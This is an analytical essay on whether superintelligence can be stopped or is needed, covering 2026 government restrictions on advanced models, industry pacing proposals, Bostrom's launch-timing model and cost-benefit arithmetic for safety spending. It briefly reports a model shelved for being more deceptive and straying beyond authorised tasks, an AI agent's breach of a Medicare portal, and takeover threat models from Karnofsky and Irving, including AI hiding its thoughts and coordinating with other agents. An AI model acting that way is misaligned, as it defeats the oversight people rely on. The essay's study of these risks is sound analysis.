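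On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

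Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards limiting what Fable 5 would do in computer security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The legal basis was shaky. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export-control category for the numbers that make up a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold of danger.

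The government relaxed the controls after less than three weeks, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By November the company had released Fable 5.2. The order restricted the use of finished models but not the training of new ones, so by itself it shows only that delay is possible. Still, a government made a leading AI company switch off its best product almost at once, which counts against the claim that nobody could stop these companies. To stop training, a government would need clearer legal powers and would have to keep using them for years.

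The US government has kept some of this control. In June it persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and in August it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models without publishing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

OpenAI has also voluntarily held back a model. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI was thus willing to give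 up some revenue, at least for a while. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision stopped one product and delayed the company's progress by weeks, while its research continued.

### The proposals of late 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

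OpenAI's leaders followed in November with a proposal for limits. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want the leading companies to agree on how far AI may exceed people, and to raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

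A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here *L* is the model's average prediction error, or loss, calculated from the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing at random among ten options. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

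Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. He thinks a limit based on loss would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system.

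*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models' abilities. Companies might relabel such work as safety research or product development, so the paper favors a broad definition that sometimes counts harmless work over a narrow one that misses dangerous work. A compute limit defined this way would be harder to evade than a limit on perplexity, though inspectors would need to see how companies use their computers.

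All of these are plans for delay. Amodei wants slower progress. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to rise. They say they would rather never build superintelligence, but that would amount to a stop only if nobody ever found adequate safeguards and every serious competitor had accepted the same rule. So far, no company has made a commitment to any of this that outsiders could enforce.

Political leaders have been less specific. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, disclosure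 of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

Neither plan would prohibit superintelligence, since a government could sign both and still pay for a system it believed it could control. The plans are not yet evidence that even a delay is possible, because no state has agreed to give anything up. But an international body with the right to inspect data centres would provide the checks that a mutual pause depends on. If the United States and China let each other's inspectors in, that would be a first sign that a stop was feasible.

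### Believing that it is inevitable

A belief that nobody can stop superintelligence can help make itself true. A sound bank can fail because customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which gives others more reason to do the same. Similarly, a company that would prefer to wait may build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to, and its spending then convinces the rivals that they were right to expect the same of it. Amodei uses a version of this reasoning in his essay when he writes that not building AI may simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

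According to Borretti, the belief also distorts the work of people who want to make AI safe. If they are certain that superintelligence is coming, they look only for ways to make it go well, even if none exist. This is unfair to the researchers who campaign for a halt, but the risk is real. People who think superintelligence can't be prevented won't try to prevent it, and if enough people think this way, any chance of preventing it will disappear.

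The process can also run in reverse, because it depends on what people expect of one another. When Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei, each company had a little more reason to think the others might slow down, though a company gives up much less by making a public statement than by cancelling a training run.

O'Sullivan argues that companies that want money and light regulation benefit when people believe nobody can stop them. Military planners can use the same belief to ask for larger budgets. A managed slowdown can also benefit the leading companies. Karpf, who says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Limiting everyone to their present pace would keep Anthropic in front, which is one reason Karpf doubts that the industry should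 be allowed to regulate itself.

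## Do people need superintelligence?

Whether people need superintelligence depends on what they want it for. For someone like Larry Page, who sees digital minds as the next stage of life, superintelligence is nearly the goal itself. Most people who welcome it want something else, such as a cure for cancer. They need superintelligence only if they cannot get that soon enough without it.

"Everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence," Max Tegmark says in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute adds that a superintelligence might help eradicate war, disease and poverty by inventing new technologies. On this view, such problems persist because people aren't clever enough to solve them. That is plausible for Alzheimer's disease, whose cause nobody fully understands, but less so for measles, which still kills about 100,000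 people a year although doctors have had a cheap vaccine since 1963.

### Disease and ageing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed case that people would benefit in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That might include preventing nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years.

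Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. He therefore thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubts they could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and often build on one another.

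Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. Suppose half of patients survive without a drug. To show reliably that a drug raises survival to 55 percent, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 90 percent, about 20 in each group are enough. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because their effects may take decades to appear. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing.

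Each of Amodei's geniuses is only somewhat better than the best people. A critic of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong objects that he gives no reason why AI would stop there. Amodei's answer is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, a huge number of expert researchers would bring most of the medical benefit, and minds far beyond theirs would add much less. Some definitions would count millions of cooperating experts as a superintelligence, but his argument doesn't require any one of them to be a mind that people could not understand.

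### Whether science is short of intelligence

Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps some projects more than others, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force with too few planes. Kevin Kelly, who doubts that superhuman AI makes sense as a concept, goes further. On The Technium, he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Amodei agrees that new data are needed, but expects AI to design the experiments and direct the robots or people who carry them out.

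A recent survey gives some idea of what happens when thinking takes less time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, questioned 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

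These are people's own estimates, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. AI can also be helping even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and one in ten is right. If AI supplies a hundred ideas, the backlog grows by ninety. But if AI also picks out ideas with a one in five chance of being right, the laboratory makes two discoveries a year instead of one.

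More intelligence would help some fields more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects mathematics and theoretical computer science to speed up first, because computers can easily check the results. In biology, someone usually has to make the predicted molecule and test it in living cells. Laboratory robots can do some chemistry, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. For now, many biologists may gain more from a faster laboratory than from a more intelligent AI assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though all of them had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT.

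### Deaths from delay and deaths from haste

Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, so people may defeat most cancers this century without superintelligence. The advantage of superintelligence is speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that speed matters enormously because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

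His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

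$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Safety research may reduce the risk over time, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). The best wait is:

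$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them, about 2 percent of everyone, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are almost equal from the start, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk fell by just 1 percent a year, people alive today would do best to launch as soon as it was below 69 percent, because waiting longer would reduce it too slowly to make up for the deaths.

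The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Every row starts with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first two waits are Bostrom's own results, and the others come from putting different numbers into his formula.

| Assumption | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic figures | 19% | 8 months |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 15% | 2.6 years |
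| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 11 years |
| People die at today's actual rate until the launch | 6% | 11 years |
| Other medicine has already raised remaining life to 200 years | 4% | 16 years |

The fourth row corrects an important simplification in Bostrom's model. In the model, a person's risk of death is the same in every remaining year of life, so 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8 percent of the world's population, or 62 million people a year (170,000 a day). Most of these deaths come in old age, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so an earlier launch would not make them safer. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

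The last row is the most relevant to whether people need superintelligence. Bostrom's basic model assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. He accepts that it could make sense to wait decades longer for superintelligence if another treatment for ageing were on its way.

Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Suppose that a trillion more people will be born if humanity survives, and that each will live 80 years whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Counting their lives adds 10,000 years per person alive today, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in his first calculation from 97 percent to about 12 percent. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they make extinction less likely.

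The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving those generations out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The need for consent is a strong objection to using the calculation as policy, since surgeons also need the patient's consent, however good the odds.

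Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He comes closest to a recommendation with the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly to AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the finished system instead of guessing what it would be like. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by pushing the work into secret military projects.

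### Abundance

Poverty could fall a long way without any further improvement in what AI can do. If the compute cost of a given AI job keeps falling at the fourfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost this much in ten years:

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

Almost anyone might then be able to afford a run like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", because intellectual work would become a standard product that many suppliers sell cheaply. A village clinic might afford analysis that only a leading research hospital can pay for now. But if costs only halved each year, the same job would still cost about $1 million.

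Making intellectual work cheap would not make everything else cheap. If design accounts for a tenth of the cost of a house, free design cuts the price by 10 percent, and the buyer still pays for land, bricks and labour. A superintelligence might find much cheaper ways to build, perhaps with robots, but ordinary economic growth also makes people richer. Average income takes about 116 years to rise tenfold at 2 percent growth a year, and about 24 years at 10 percent. As with medicine, superintelligence could bring abundance sooner, but people don't strictly need it to become rich.

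### Protection from other dangers

A superintelligence might also protect people from pandemics, nuclear war or a danger nobody has thought of. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, and that every year of waiting exposes it to these other dangers. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

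Binder's approach can still justify a much longer wait than Bostrom's. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and AI risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. With the same AI risk, Bostrom's basic figures gave a wait of eight months. The results differ because Binder's aim is humanity's survival, while Bostrom's is longer lives for the people alive now.

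Some protection against catastrophes doesn't require superintelligence. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Governments could stockpile better masks and improve ventilation in public buildings before the next pandemic. Preventing a nuclear war depends at least as much on what governments want as on how intelligent their advisers are.

A country is most likely to need superintelligence for defence against other people's AI, since a weaker system might lose to a rival's stronger one. Genewein and colleagues argue that cheap versions of today's AI would be enough for a great deal of work, but they make an exception for such contests. This need exists only because someone else might build a superintelligence, so it gives humanity as a whole no reason to want one. Defenders also don't always have to match an attacker, because once they have fixed a flaw in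 a program, even a much cleverer attacker cannot use it.

People might also want superintelligence to help make AI safe. This reason is partly circular, because the hardest safety problems arise only if someone builds a superintelligence. Less capable AI can also help with safety research, and people have a better chance of checking its work. If the research did require a superintelligence, people would have to trust the system before they knew whether it was safe. Bostrom's proposed pause reduces this problem by letting researchers test a system under controlled conditions before its release, unless the system can deceive them during the tests.

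### What the alternatives give up

Several researchers have proposed ways to get most of the benefits without an all-purpose system that acts on its own.

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, such as AlphaFold | Superhuman skill at one task | Problems that span many fields or have little data |
| Drexler's AI services (2019) | Superhuman skill at a wide range of tasks | A single system that can run a whole project |
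| Bengio's Scientist AI (2025) | Understanding and prediction | Acting in the world |
| Aguirre's tool AI (2025) | Any two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence | AGI that combines all three |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence (2025) | Superhuman ability in chosen fields | Open-ended autonomy |

Narrow AI has the best record. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and its creators shared a Nobel Prize. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer specialised systems, and AlphaFold's success fits their view. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and few other problems have a comparable dataset. AlphaFold also doesn't choose which proteins to study or turn its predictions into drugs.

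Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a large collection of AI services that each do a limited job and then stop. One might design a bridge while another checks the design for faults. Together they could do nearly everything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but people would decide which jobs to combine and why. That would give people more control but make large projects slower.

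Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could suggest experiments or estimate whether another AI's plan would cause harm. But a user could still create an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having a simple program carry out each answer.

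In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would ban AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would allow a chatbot that only answers questions, because it is not autonomous, and a self-driving car, because it is not general. He would enforce the ban with legal limits on compute, which assumes that governments can make the ban hold. By late 2026, AI agents were already finishing some programming tasks that take people a week, so companies may be close to building a system he would ban, if they haven't already.

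Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wants AI to keep superhuman ability, but only on particular problems and under human control. Medicine is one of his main examples. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20 percent for experienced doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books. His proposal gives up less ability than the others, but it relies more on developers being able to keep a very capable system within its limits.

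A common objection to all five is that useful tools tend to turn into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that only gives advice, and that systems learn better when they can choose what to try next. The history of language models supports this. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 as a chatbot that answered questions, and within three years companies were selling agents that browse the web and write whole programs. Narrow tools can also become parts of agents. Zou, for instance, has built systems in which language models carry out research using specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

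This drift results from what companies choose to build and customers choose to buy, and AlphaFold itself has never become an agent. The objection is therefore strongest against proposals that rely on developers' restraint, and weaker against Aguirre's proposal, which would make the last step illegal.

### Danger without superintelligence

Rejecting superintelligence would not remove all the danger, because large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous too. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes vastly more calculation than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI already owns enough computers to run a great many copies. In round numbers, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of calculation could run this many copies for a year:

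$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 320\ \text{million}$$

Karnofsky thinks that a group of AI copies roughly as large as the population of the United States could defeat humanity if they worked together, even if none of them were cleverer than a capable person. They could earn money, break into computer systems, pay people to help them and set up their own servers.

His argument shows convincingly what so many systems could do, but not that they would turn against people. To do that, they would need goals that conflict with people's and would have to cooperate without their owners noticing and stopping them. Even so, the benefits and the dangers may arrive at the same level of ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses his definition of the "country of geniuses" again, this time to describe the AI that worries him. A law that banned only machines cleverer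 than any person would still let a company run 320 million that were equally clever.

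## What follows if superintelligence cannot be ruled out?

Nobody has shown that superintelligence is coming, and nobody has shown that it isn't. The beneficial-AI movement argues that people should prepare for it anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. There is more than a negligible chance that superintelligence will arrive and cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe could kill everyone.
3. Preparation can make it less likely.
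4. Preparation may take decades.

If all four premises are true, it makes sense to do some preparation now. Someone can accept them and still think superintelligence will probably never exist. Supporters often leave the third premise unstated, but the argument needs it, because work that has no chance of helping isn't justified, however great the danger.

### Insurance and asteroids

The Future of Life Institute compares a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison is useful but limited, because an insurer pays out after a fire and nobody could be compensated after human extinction. Safety research is more like a smoke alarm, which is worth buying only if it works. Insurers can also use past records to estimate how often houses burn down, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

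Stuart Russell argues that the right time to start preparing for superintelligence depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. Andrew Ng has compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, implying that it is too distant to matter now. Russell thinks this is the wrong analogy because companies are already trying hard to build superhuman AI, and that a better one would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

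The case for starting early is weaker than the asteroid comparison suggests. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but AI researchers in 1990 could not have known that the leading systems of 2026 would be language models, and much of the safety work they might have done would have been useless. This objection is weaker now that researchers can study very capable systems directly.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will take care of the risks. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it.

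### An example with numbers

The expected benefit of preparation is:

$$p \times e \times L$$

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without preparation, *e* is the share of that risk which preparation removes, and *L* is the loss. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within 20 years, and a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone if it does. Then *p* is 1 percent. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so the loss of 340 million Americans comes to $3.4 quadrillion, without counting anyone else. If a $10 billion research programme removes a hundredth of the risk, its expected benefit is:

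$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times \$3.4\ \text{quadrillion} = \$340\ \text{billion}$$

That is 34 times what it costs. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $340 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| 0.001% | 1% | $340 million | $10 billion | No |
| 1% | 0.001% | $340 million | $10 billion | No |
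| 1% | 1% | $340 billion | $1 trillion | No |
| 10% | 10% | $34 trillion | $1 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | −1% (the work adds to the risk) | −$340 billion | $10 billion | No |

With the cost and effectiveness in the first row, the programme is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,400, which is one possible threshold for calling the risk "not negligible".

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per American. He points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was around 0.3 percent. In his baseline case, the risk from AI is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. He finds that the country should spend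 15.8 percent of its output on reducing the risk every year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

The 15.8 percent looks far too high on Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's output, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent. He also assumes that lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent would take a whole year's output, about $85,000 per person, for a reduction worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return only about 40 cents.

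So at a risk of 1 percent, the case for spending depends on preparation being more effective than Jones assumes. The first few billion dollars may well be, because a good idea for making AI safe could be cheap to find. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, even at the very low risk estimate it attributes to Yann LeCun. But that figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, which no known research programme can promise.

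In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he is unsure how much to worry. He calculates that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but that would be a large reduction for one profession to achieve.

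### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

A common objection is that this kind of multiplication can justify anything. For example, some people feared that particle colliders might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) values each life at $5 million, which puts the loss of the roughly 6.8 billion people then alive at $34 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would have an expected cost of $34 billion, several times the price of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had good reason to think the true chance was far smaller, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

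Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If a thousand trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth a thousand lives today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that such arguments prove too much, because they imply that governments should reduce the risk even if people now alive must make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

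The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is much weaker when the risk itself is not tiny. A 1 percent risk is about the same as an average American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and people consider seat belts a reasonable precaution. But the objection can still apply if preparation is very unlikely to work. If a research grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, its donor is relying on a tiny probability however large the danger is.

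A related complaint is that countless things "cannot be ruled out", including Floridi's example of an unknown relative leaving you ten million dollars. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the worry that progress would become impossible if people refused to accept even the remotest risks. This objection is a good reply to anyone who argues only from possibility. The case for taking superintelligence seriously has more support, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more capable AI, and more than half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 percent or more.

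### Distraction and acceleration

Many critics think talk of superintelligence takes attention away from harm AI is already doing. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calls worrying about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, starts with an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

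In experiments with more than 10,000 British and American participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. The experiments tested public concern and did not cover money or engineers' time, which are limited. A security team that spends a month on a hypothetical AI takeover cannot spend it securing a portal that people already use, even if a higher probability of catastrophe makes that month easier to justify.

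The last objection is that preparation may speed up development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements, partly to make it do what people want. The same approach later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Some philosophers have made a more general argument with the example of a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Equipment that prevents small slips lets the climber get higher, so the final fall is worse. The example assumes that the equipment can't prevent the final fall, but safety researchers hope to prevent its equivalent in AI. Still, unlike the objection about tiny probabilities, this one becomes more serious as the danger grows, because work that brings a dangerous system closer then does more harm. It is a reason to choose carefully between kinds of preparation, since some, such as making better masks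 for a pandemic, don't make AI more capable.

### Irving's coin flip and Pinker's reply

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim the number is precise. He gives it because several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now.

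Irving argues that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone, according to *Media Monitor* (2026): hacking into computers, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He adds that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. Two years earlier, he told TIME that making AI do what people want was a solvable problem and that researchers were making slow progress on it (TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*).

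The four skills show how an AI could kill people, but not that it would try. Unresolved debates are also a weak reason to choose 50 percent, since they are just as compatible with 5 or 90 percent. But Irving's argument against waiting doesn't depend on the exact number, because people who wait for evidence that would arrive too late have in effect decided to do nothing.

Pinker gave the best-known sceptical answer of the autumn in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". He holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His later *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) returns to the difference between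 AI safety and AI doom, and opens with the *AI 2027* ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker dismisses figures such as Alexander's estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points", Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect this to end just below the human level. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would get simple sums right, which GPT-4 then solved. Pinker is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. But a government that spends nothing on preparation is also guessing, either that the risk is close to zero or that nothing would help.

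### Measures that make sense either way

According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated. Some measures are worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. Hospitals need secure software whether the attacker is a superintelligence, an ordinary AI agent or a human hacker. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, also favour making society more resilient.

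Research and monitoring have support on both sides too. In *against doom and pause ai*, the blogger segyges opposes a pause partly because campaigning for one hinders interventions that might be better, such as research into what happens inside a model, safety tests, and conditions that a model must meet before its release. Such work is also useful for present systems. Monitoring can also help people decide whether they need stricter measures, if the danger appears gradually and they have agreed in advance how to respond. Irving expects neither the evidence nor the agreement to come in time.

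### Limits and prohibition

Stricter measures need stronger premises. The table uses the earlier value of $3.4 quadrillion, with invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences | $50 billion, but they prevent $60 billion of ordinary damage | 1% | Zero |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| Binding limits on development | $3 trillion in delayed benefits | 10% | 0.9% |
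| Prohibition | $150 trillion in lost benefits | 90% | 4.9% |

Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent should favour the first three and oppose the last, while someone who puts it at 10 percent could favour all four, though neither dismisses superintelligence. The thresholds also depend on what people think they would lose. If a prohibition cost only $15 trillion, it would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.5 percent.

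Published calculations differ even more than this. Bostrom's first calculation favoured launching a superintelligence at any risk below 97 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* would allow developing transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent, even if AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year. Bostrom's figure is much higher because he counts the benefit of far longer lives, whereas extra money matters less to people as they get richer.

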